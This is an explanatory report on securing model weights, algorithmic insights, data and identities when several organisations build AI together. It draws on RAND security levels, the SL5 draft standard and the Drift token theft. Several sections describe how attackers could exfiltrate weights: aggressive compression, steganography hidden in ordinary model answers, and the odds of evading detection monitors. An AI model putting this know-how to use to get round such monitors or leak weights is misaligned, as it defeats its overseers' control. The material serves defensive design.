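# Access control and trust architecture for AI development shared across organisations

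## What organisations share when they build AI together, and who might steal it

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may use a system or file and what they may do with it. Usually one organisation decides both, because it hires the staff, owns the machines, and can close an account the day somebody leaves. Advanced AI is often developed by several organisations. One company trains a model, a second runs the computers, and others supply data or test the result. People from each need access to things the others want to protect. The trust architecture of such a project is the set of decisions about who must rely on whom, for what, and on what evidence.

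### Who works with whom

Renting computing capacity is the most visible of these arrangements. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed a six-year, $35 billion deal for cloud capacity with the start-up Lambda, as Kitson reported in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (2026). This was one of many such deals, and The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also covers agreements with SpaceX and Google. The supplier may also be a competitor. The AI lab xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Alderson described in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026).

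A lab that serves users from rented machines has to put its model weights on them. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a lab's weights are therefore at most as secure as its computing providers. This limit applies wherever the provider's staff can read what their machines contain, and hardware that kept them out would loosen it. The post also claims that Anthropic is probably breaking its own safety policy, which depends on a further judgement that the company could not withstand corporate espionage teams at those providers.

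Labs also buy data and the labour to prepare it. The published documentation for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI with Google's support, lists evaluators including METR, which measures how far an AI can carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals. Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers.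 Some evaluators only send a model questions, while others may need to inspect its weights.

Research consortia and joint programmes with government laboratories spread the work over even more institutions. Proposed multinational AI projects would make governments themselves partners, each with its own security service and definition of a foreigner.

In an invented project, Lab A, in the United States, owns a model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights). Cloud company B runs the machines. Hospital network C, in Germany, holds patient records that A wants to use to train the model further. Firm D supplies data workers and evaluators in several countries.

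### What a thief or a saboteur gains

At two bytes per parameter, A's weights fill about four terabytes. They are the most valuable thing in the project, for reasons set out in a study of how to protect them by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Producing weights takes computing power, data and expertise. Estimates of training cost were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy cost, on 2024 estimates, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained that a lab's monitoring no longer applies to a copy on somebody else's computers, and that further training can remove the model's built-in refusals. A saboteur would rather change the weights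 than take them. Altered weights affect every later user, as Hurel and colleagues point out, whereas tricking a chatbot into misbehaving affects one session.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. A thief could use them to build a similar model, and perhaps the next one as well. They are much harder to guard than weights. RAND observes that a model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take away, and that many more people need to know it. This is partly why RAND chose to study weights, so the best-developed advice in the field covers the asset that is easier to protect. Theft of know-how is a real danger. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the company's AI supercomputing centres.

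Training data varies more in sensitivity. Much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, where a thief could also get it. C's patient records are more sensitive because a hospital can't replace a stolen medical history as it would a stolen password. The records might also leak through the model, since researchers have recovered some of the training data of GPT-2, an early language model, by querying it. A saboteur would instead add false or malicious examples to the data, to make the model unreliable or to plant a hidden behaviour in it.

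A thief who steals code gets the insights written into it and learns how the project is defended. A saboteur who can change the code could run their own instructions alongside the weights. Credentials (passwords, keys and the digital tokens that stand in for them) are valuable only because they give access to everything else. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen the tokens of Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data and, according to Salesloft, were looking mainly for more credentials.

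### The terms of access control

Suppose one of D's evaluators asks to run a test on A's model. *Authentication* establishes who or what is asking, in this case the evaluator and their laptop. *Authorisation* decides what the evaluator may do, which might include running the test but not downloading the model. Either can fail without the other. For example, a thief with the evaluator's credentials passes authentication, and the damage then depends on what the evaluator was authorised to do.

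Under the principle of *least privilege*, each user or program therefore gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. *Zero trust* is a broader design in which the system checks every request and grants no access merely because a request comes from inside the network. The older approach of guarding the edge of the company network and applying fewer checks inside it makes little sense when only B's staff are inside B's network.

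A *trust domain* is the set of users and machines whose identities one organisation issues and vouches for. A company usually has one, but the invented project has four. A's systems can't tell on their own whether a name in D's domain belongs to a real employee, so A has to trust D or find a way to check.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection a project needs depends on who might try to get in. The scale now in use comes from the RAND study, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5) by what it takes to stop each class. The sizes and budgets below are the rough upper figures that Nevo gave to Rodriguez and Harris.

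| Class | Typical attacker | Effort behind one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks on many sites at once | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Dozens of people, $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access | SL3 |
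| OC4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Thousands of people, $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. These fall into nine categories, including malicious code, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, break-ins, and the bribery or blackmail of staff. The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. The team then placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it protects against. Eight of the 38 vectors were out of reach for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states.

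Each level includes the requirements of those below it. SL1 already requires least privilege and a modest form of zero trust. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops, but relies on staff being honest. To protect against dishonest staff, SL3 cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, requires the rest to use software that makes copying difficult, and adds a second independent layer of defence. SL4 requires four such layers and puts critical safeguards into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers, and a completely isolated network wherever the model is not serving users. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being; a draft standard for it now exists.

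The upper levels of this scale are less firmly established than the numbering suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, and others thought nothing would stop a determined major state. The budgets may also be out of date. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI is helping attackers to find weaknesses and work at larger scale, so $10,000 probably buys more hacking than it did in 2024. The scale also measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND left the poisoning of training data out of its list of vectors, and reaching SL4 would not show that C's patient records were safe.

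### What changes with several organisations

RAND wrote its measures for an AI company securing itself. One of its SL3 requirements is that suppliers' security should match the company's own, and meeting that requirement is most of the difficulty in a shared project.

One of B's system administrators may have as much access to A's weights as any of A's own engineers. That makes the administrator an insider in RAND's sense, but A did not interview them and cannot dismiss them. The organisations also have no common staff directory, so if one of D's evaluators resigns, their account stays open until D tells A. Laws differ too, and a background check or a kind of monitoring that is lawful for staff in one country may be unlawful in another. If something leaks, A can end a contract or sue a company, but by then the weights are gone. The underlying problem is that A owns the weights but B runs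 the machines that hold them, so B's machines have to enforce whatever rules A sets, and B's administrators control those machines.

The two best-known leaks of capable models both involved approved outsiders. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected external researchers in 2023, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2024 somebody posted a model belonging to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed a client's employee. These cases show that a model can leak through outsiders who have approved access, but they are not good evidence about how a closely guarded model would fare, because Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither company was treating its model as critical to secure.

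Each partner in the invented project therefore has different worries. A fears that B's staff will copy the weights, that D's people will steal its methods, and that someone will tamper with C's data before it reaches the model. C fears that A or B will be able to read its records, or that someone will recover them from the finished model. B has other customers on its machines and wants A's experimental code and D's test programs isolated from those customers. D fears blame for a leak that began with a stolen account. It also has to protect its test questions, because the tests would be worthless if A trained the model on them. The other three would have good reasons to refuse a design that satisfied only A.

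### The arithmetic of many partners

Suppose, for illustration, that every partner holds the same secret and that each has a 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes it. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in a year among *n* partners is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 23% for five partners and about 40% for ten. Over three years, the chance for five partners is about 54%. For ten partners to have the same 5% annual risk as a single organisation, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5%. Nevo makes the same point about individuals. If 50 people have full access to the weights and each can be trusted with 98% confidence, the chance of a leak is still almost two in three.

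Breaches at different organisations are probably not independent, because organisations buy from the same suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations by corrupting the updates of one company's network-management software. In 2022 a criminal group entered Okta, a firm that manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there reached 366 companies. If A, B, C and D all relied on such a supplier, they would tend to be breached in the same years.

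If five partners each have a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure is 25% if breaches never coincide, about 23% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide. Shared suppliers make breaches more likely to coincide, so they lower the chance of at least one exposure but raise the chance that everyone fails together, with no unaffected partner left to notice or help.

Joining the project also raises each partner's own risk, so the 5% is not fixed. Attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records. A breach at D could likewise give attackers a login to B, so an attacker who wants A's weights can start with whichever partner is weakest.

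The formula counts only the partners that hold the secret, so sharing it with fewer partners lowers the risk. With the made-up numbers for the invented project, the yearly risk would be about 19% if all four organisations could expose A's weights. It would be just under 10% if C and D never received anything from which the weights could be copied.

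## Separating weights, code and data into zones

A zone is a group of machines and rooms with a single set of rules about what may enter and leave. To keep its weights from C and D, A must put them in a zone that neither can reach. Its code and data need zones of their own, because more people have to use them and the rules that suit weights would stop that work.

### Listing what there is to protect

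Designing the zones starts with an inventory. For each asset, the partners write down who owns it, how big it is, which people and programs need to read it, and where every copy is stored. Copies are easy to overlook, but a thief could use one in place of the original. They include the weights that training programs save at intervals in case of a crash and the smaller versions that engineers make to reduce running costs.

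The inventory should also cover the model's inputs and outputs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts both as critical assets, because a saboteur could poison the inputs and a rival could use the outputs to train an imitation. Some assets are subject to two partners' restrictions. For example, if A trains its model on C's patient records, the new weights belong to A but may reveal information about C's patients.

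The most useful question for sorting assets into zones is which programs must read the weights themselves. Programs that train the model, run it or study its internal workings must do so. Most other work needs only the model's answers. For example, one of D's evaluators can send the model a thousand questions from a different zone without access to the weight files.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

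The most detailed published design of this kind is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 to work out how AI labs could reach RAND's top security level. A small core team works with about a hundred specialists from labs, governments and data-centre companies. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists its chief executive, Philip Reiner, as a member of the team. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, with a note that this does not imply their endorsement.

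Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that labs could be ready by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, which is a leading state's top-priority operation with years to work and expertise well ahead of anything public. Its main case is a lab whose AI is close to doing all of its research. Such a lab would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it, so the design has no connection to the public.

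The outer boundary is an air gap, meaning no cable or wireless link joins the network to any other. Inside it, researchers write code, run experiments and use weaker models. *Weight enclaves* are isolated parts of this network that hold the weights and run only approved code. Researchers send programs to an enclave and get results back without logging in to the machines that hold the weights.

The research network may span several sites, but each enclave must sit in a single facility. Every room with access to the network must be hardened, with no windows or wireless devices, and only specially vetted staff may enter unescorted. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that if one has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the traffic.

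Data from outside first goes to a *staging area*, which is physically separate from the internal systems. Software scans it for malicious content, including examples meant to corrupt a model in training and text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. The scan covers images, code and test questions as well as training data. Anything suspicious or ambiguous goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample. Staff record which version of the scanner cleared each file so they can scan it again when a better version is available.

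The scanner is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably catches malicious data from a sophisticated attacker, and list this among their open questions. A staging area therefore lets A stop bad data and record where it came from, but does not justify believing that all the data it lets through is clean.

### Capping what leaves the enclave

The most unusual part of the design is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It relies on weights being much larger than answers, so the limit can let answers through while making the weights slow to steal. An intruder who controls every computer inside still can't exceed this limit, even if nobody notices the theft. A software limit would be weaker, because an intruder with administrator's rights could turn it off.

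The draft lets each organisation choose the rate. Suppose A stores its weights at one byte per parameter, which is cheaper to run than two, so they fill 2 terabytes (TB). The table shows how long a thief would take to copy them out at two possible rates, with and without compressing them first.

| What the thief sends | At 1 MB per second | At 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter (2 TB) | 23 days | 6.3 years |
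| The same, compressed fourfold (500 GB) | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| Two-byte weights compressed 16-fold (250 GB) | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| Two-byte weights compressed 100-fold (40 GB) | 11 hours | 46 days |
| *Output left for all users, at 4 bytes per token* | *250,000 tokens per second* | *2,500 tokens per second* |

At 10 kB per second, stealing the uncompressed weights would probably take longer than the model stays valuable. But that limit allows only about 2,500 tokens per second, which is very little for a whole project. If each AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, 50 agents would use all of it.

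Raising the cap on the outbound data rate speeds up legitimate output and weight theft by the same factor. At any given rate, sending out 2 TB of weights takes as long as sending out 500 billion tokens of output. A can improve on that ratio only by making its outputs smaller or its weights harder to shrink. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or summarising experimental results inside the enclave. The strong model could also send out only a plan, which a weaker model outside would carry out.

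Compression can shrink the answers too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, start with a token's number in a fixed vocabulary, which takes about 17 bits, roughly half of the 4 bytes assumed above. They then run the same small language model at both ends of the link. The model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only enough to correct the prediction. On real chat logs this cut the size about tenfold without losing any information, which would let a 10 kB cap carry around 48,000 tokens per second. But both ends must compute identical predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can garble the message.

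Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme scheme, in which a weak model outside drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, and the strong model sends back only yes-or-no replies. With these replies, the weak model solved 23% to 72% of the problems that previously only the strong model could solve on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These figures overstate the method's benefit because the strong model had the correct answers when it replied, and on the easier benchmarks the weak model did almost as well by answering its own questions. The tenfold compression is the more dependable result for A.

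Thieves can use compression as well, and they can tolerate more damage than a company serving customers because they have time to repair the model afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated that a thief could shrink weights stored at 16 bits per parameter by a factor of 16 to 100. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After some retraining, it scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice test, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter, fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it got far less retraining.

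The evidence for compressing weights a hundredfold or more is weaker. It is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model still gave good answers. Bigger models seemed easier to compress, so A should not assume that its own would be hard to compress.

If A compresses its answers tenfold and a thief compresses the weights 16-fold, sending out the weights takes as long as sending 1.2 trillion tokens of answers, which is better for A than the original 500 billion. If the thief compresses the weights a hundredfold, the figure falls to about 190 billion. A therefore has to base its cap on the smallest version of the weights that would still be worth stealing, and that size is uncertain by a factor of six or more.

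Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on the rate of outbound data among the measures introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 to stop non-state attackers. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, described the limits as preliminary and gave no rate. At that stage they served partly to flag unusual traffic volumes, which security systems then blocked. The company expected to lower the rates until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also found that imposing limits forced it to learn where its data was going.

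Capping how much data can leave over a network cable doesn't stop someone from carrying it out on a disk. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a pocket notebook, and B's technicians handle drives every day.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who has taken over the server can avoid conspicuous transfers by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's normal output, through slight changes in the choice of words. Accomplices with user accounts then collect the pieces. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this would take as

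*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the size of the weights in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance *p* of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

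Their upper assumptions for a text-only service are 200,000 accounts and hidden data in a tenth of the output. A model of 1.8 trillion parameters would then take about 6,000 days to leak, or about 190 days if the thief compressed it 32-fold. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, compression raises the thief's chance of success from under 1% to about 83%. These figures depend on guesses, particularly the detection rate, which the formula holds constant however much data the thief takes. But they show that a defence relying on eventual detection gets much weaker as the theft gets shorter.

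Checking the answers can both reduce *s* and raise *p*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) relies on the fact that an honest server chooses its words by a known procedure. A separate checker with the same model can tell whether that procedure would plausibly have produced an answer, and hiding data in an answer makes it deviate from the procedure. Rounding also makes honest machines' answers differ slightly, so some room for hiding data remains.

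A checker that runs all day will also raise more false alarms than expected if it uses an ordinary statistical test, because the test's stated false-alarm rate holds only for one look at a fixed amount of data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) examines tests that keep their stated rate however often the checker looks at the data.

The cap and the checker work well together. If checking limited a thief to a tenth of A's 10 kB per second, stealing even the 250 GB version would take about eight years. But the checker must also hold the weights, so it belongs inside the enclave, on a machine the main server can't control.

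### Training at one site or several

The cap works only if nothing as large as the weights ever needs to leave, which is not the case when one model is trained at several sites. In the simplest method, each site has a full copy of the weights and works on different data. After every step, the sites exchange gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments with one number for each parameter. At two bytes per number, A's gradients take up 4 TB. Sending them once at 10 kB per second would take almost 13 years, and training involves many thousands of steps.

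Low-communication training methods let each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their results. Combining them every 500 steps instead of every step would cut total traffic 500-fold. But a single exchange could still be as large as the weights, and even after hundredfold compression it would take 46 days to send over A's capped link.

These methods are more useful if the data travels by road or air. The draft standard forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires anything over the cap to move on encrypted drives, under guard. One 4 TB delivery per day averages 46 MB per second, or 4,600 times the cap. Daily deliveries would not work for training that exchanges gradients every few seconds, but they might work for training that exchanges them once a day. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which several sites do reinforcement learning (training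 by trial and reward) and couriers carry the gradients between them daily.

The paper leaves open whether any long-distance link could withstand an attack by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none could, the paper accepts that the rule on drives might severely restrict or prevent training across sites.

A lab may still need more than one site, because no single supplier has enough power or chips. The restriction matters much less for running a finished model than for training it, since each site needs a new drive only when the model changes. A would therefore have the least trouble training in one enclave and opening others only to run the finished model. Each extra site holds another copy that could be stolen, but A could at least mark the copies. Brown and colleagues embedded a hidden code for time and location in one layer of a model's weights, and could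 still read it after light retraining. They did not test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it.

### Why methods are harder to fence off

None of this protects algorithmic insights, because a thousand-word description of a training method is about 6 kB, and A's cap would let it out in under a second.

RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones include reading over somebody's shoulder, recruiting former employees and getting people to reveal information in conversation. The experts worried most about attacks through people. Amateurs could use some vectors, such as exposed passwords, because these depend on the defender's carelessness.

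The value of an insight has little to do with how hard it is to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that attention, the central mechanism of modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Improved methods have also been very valuable, halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

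Researchers need to discuss methods to do their jobs, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on *compartments*, which limit how much any one person or system knows. Their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who is choosing training data and needs to know how her company's secret training recipe depends on the data.

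- At ISL1, Chen opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe.
- At ISL2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary.
- At ISL3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with a code name. Its owner approves the request, a member writes a summary with the secrets removed, and a monitoring system logs the transfer.
- At ISL4, two people must approve. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a mark that would identify it if it leaked.
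- At ISL5, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and the answer reaches her on a drive handed over under a two-person rule.

Each step reduces what a thief could gain by compromising Chen, but also slows her work. Suppose an answer that used to take ten minutes now takes two working days. If she needs five answers, each depending on the last, she waits two weeks before she can start her experiment. A summary may also leave out a detail whose importance only Chen would have seen. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to a second one, which is awkward in a field where good ideas often combine several specialities.

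The experts largely agreed that the higher levels are costly but needed against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether any particular company's secrets justify the cost. A company can choose different levels for different assets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

That combination would suit A. B, C and D never need the training recipe, so excluding them would barely slow research, but dividing A's own researchers would slow it a lot. A could begin with strict barriers between companies and a few large compartments inside A. It would also have to monitor its AI assistants, because a coding assistant that can read every team's files may reveal one team's secrets to another.

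### The zones for A, B, C and D

The hypothetical project can use the Task Force's layout without meeting SL5, which would require specially built facilities and much more. The project needs six zones.

| Zone | What it holds | Who works there |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave, in one hall of B's US data centre | Every copy of the weights, and the programs that train and run the model | A few of A's staff; B's technicians under escort |
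| Research network | A's code, results and cleared data | A's researchers |
| Evaluation room | D's test questions, test programs and raw results | D's evaluators |
| Staging area | Incoming data and software | A's security staff |
| Operations network | Controls for power and cooling; fault reports | B's engineers |
| Records zone, in Germany | Patient records | C's staff |

Anything that the next table does not list stays where it is.

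| Crossing | What may cross | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to staging area | D's labelled data, public data, software | A records the supplier and date |
| Staging area to research network | Data and software that pass the scan | A person reviews whatever the scan flags |
| Research network to enclave | Programs and training data | A tests and approves each program |
| Evaluation room to enclave | D's questions | A reviewer whom both A and D accept; the enclave deletes the questions after use |
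| Enclave to research network or evaluation room | Answers, scores and summaries | Hardware cap and traffic monitoring |
| Enclave to operations network | Fault codes from a fixed list | The same cap |
| Enclave to another enclave | Weights on an encrypted drive | Two people approve |
| Evaluation room to outside | D's findings | A looks for its own secrets but can't change the conclusions |
| Records zone to anywhere | Nothing by default | C decides each exception |

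D's questions need a special reviewer because safety tests often look like attacks. An evaluator may send the model the same kind of manipulative text that a staging area is meant to catch. The scanner would quarantine it, A's staff would read it, and D would lose the secrecy that makes the test useful.

The two groups of users would also compete for the capped link. If A's researchers could use all 2,500 tokens per second, they could accidentally leave too little capacity for D's tests, so each group needs a guaranteed share. The draft standard would also let D's evaluators abroad connect only from a hardened room. They could travel to one, or send their test programs through the staging area and wait for the results.

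C's records are the hardest to place because they are in Germany, the weights are in the United States, and ordinary training needs both on the same machines. Moving the records would put them on B's hardware under A's control, which is what C fears. Building a second enclave at the hospital would put a full copy of the weights in a building that A does not run. With the made-up 5% yearly risk for each organisation that holds the weights, the chance of exposure in a year would rise from just under 10% to about 14%.

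## Identifying people, machines and AI agents across organisations

The rules about what may cross between zones work only if the partners can tell who or what is making each request. A hospital employee who uploads a program to the staging area is unknown to A, and so is the program once it starts on one of B's machines.

### Checking people and their logins

The usual reference on identifying people online is the fourth revision of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST. It has three scales, each with three levels. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, so none of the four partners has to follow it, but they could write its levels into their contracts.

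| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this a real, particular person? | Basic details match a credible source | More evidence and stricter checks | A trained agent deals with the person at a supervised site and records a biometric, such as a facial image |
| Authentication: is this the person who enrolled? | One factor, such as a password | Two different factors, with a phishing-resistant option | Phishing-resistant login with a key that can't leave its device |
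| Federation: can another organisation rely on the result? | A signed statement about the login | A statement valid at one recipient only, under terms agreed beforehand | The user also proves control of a key directly to the recipient |

*Identity proofing* is the check that a person exists and is who they claim to be. The latest revision of NIST's guidelines adds controls against deepfakes and injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false material into a remote check. D's proofing matters most to the project because D hires remotely in several countries. If an impostor passes the check, later logins will not expose them, because each login confirms only that this is the person D hired. Proofing does not establish whether a real person is honest, and it need not establish their nationality, which export law may require.

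A password and a six-digit code count as two factors, but a phisher can steal both by copying the login page and passing on whatever the victim types. Phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys, prevent this. The employee's device uses a private key to sign a random challenge from the website. The browser includes the site's address in the signed message, so a signature made on a fake page fails on the real one. The guidelines now accept passkeys that sync between a person's devices, though not at level 3, because a key that can move to another device can be copied.

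After a user logs in, the website usually gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies that token can skip the login, however strong it is.

### Three ways to recognise another organisation's staff

The partners could put everyone in one central directory, or they could use *federation*, in which one organisation accepts identities issued by another. Under federation, when one of D's evaluators wants to use A's systems, D checks the login and sends A a signed statement, and A verifies the signature with D's public key. Alternatively, A could open a guest account in its own directory for each outsider, with a password or key that A issues.

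| | Central directory | Federation | Guest accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator leaves D | Access continues until D tells the directory's operator, who can then close it everywhere | D closes its own account, and new logins fail everywhere | Access continues until D tells every partner and each closes its account |
| Attackers take over D's login system | They can't issue project identities, but may steal individual credentials | They can pose as anyone at D, or invent employees, until the partners stop accepting D | They can't log in directly, but may get in through password resets sent to D's email |
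| Attackers take over the system that issues project accounts | They can pose as anyone from any partner | Only the breached partner's identities are affected | They can pose as any user of the breached host |

Federation handles departures best because D already has reasons to close a former employee's account and doesn't need to notify A when it does. Sessions already open may continue until they expire or A ends them. Guest accounts are the easiest to forget. If D had 40 evaluators, each with a guest account at both A and B, the two companies would have 80 accounts to keep consistent with D's staff list. Software can automate this through SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across systems, but only if D's records are up to date. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of access outlasting its approval as medium for evaluators who can only query a model, and high for those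 who can modify it.

A central directory makes it easy to revoke someone's access everywhere, but its operator becomes the most attractive target for attackers in the project. C would also have to let another organisation decide who counts as hospital staff.

Federation suits most people in this project. A could add protection for its most sensitive systems by registering a separate key for each outside user and requiring it alongside D's statement, as NIST's third federation level allows. Attackers who controlled D's login system would still lack those keys. Guest accounts make sense for a small supplier whose login system is too weak to rely on, provided each account has an expiry date.

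### The theft of Drift's tokens

Programs need identities too. Developers often give a program a key or token, a long string that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string gets the program's access, and some strings stay valid for months or years.

Salesloft's Drift chatbot held many of these because companies had linked it to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another with a token instead of a user's password. The Record, citing Salesloft's findings, reported that the intruders had access to the company's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. According to CyberScoop, when Salesloft published these findings it had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

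*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 to 18 August. They didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid. The thieves automated the copying of data, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. They also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a few Google Workspace accounts, but couldn't reach accounts that weren't connected to Drift.

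One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. They spent several days counting records and learning the system's limits, then copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Its alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 23 August, six days after losing the data, Cloudflare learned that the theft had affected it.

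A theft from one of Cloudflare's suppliers, a chatbot company, exposed credentials that some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Phishing-resistant login would not have stopped this theft, because the thieves used a program's access, which required no employee to log in. Replacing tokens often would have helped only if the timing was right. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its integrations every week, but the main theft came only five days after the thieves first logged in. Cloudflare also recommends limiting each integration's access and the network addresses it can connect from, which would make a stolen token less useful from the start. In September 2026, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST,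 2026).

### Giving programs short-lived identities

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running programs, called *workloads* in the standard, without storing a long-lived secret beside each one. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, identifies a workload.

1. An administrator registers the program with a central identity server. The entry gives the program a name and lists properties it must have, such as the user account it runs under and its location on disk.
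2. A small helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it can send an identity document from Amazon, which the server checks with Amazon. On other machines it can use a private key held in a security chip.
3. The server gives the helper a certificate and the entries for programs allowed on that machine. The helper creates keys for those programs, and the server signs a certificate for each.
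4. When a program starts, it asks the helper for an identity. It needs no password, because the helper asks the operating system which program is calling and what its properties are.
5. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key.

The certificate ties the program's name to a public key, and the program shows it owns the certificate by signing with the matching private key. It never sends the private key, so an eavesdropper who copies the certificate can't use it. Someone who copies a token in transit can reuse it, so SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible.

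A stolen private key works only until the certificate expires, which might be within an hour. But an intruder who still controls the program can keep requesting new certificates, so a short lifetime limits the damage only once somebody has removed the intruder. B's administrators could also make a false program look like a registered one, because they control the operating system on B's machines. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this.

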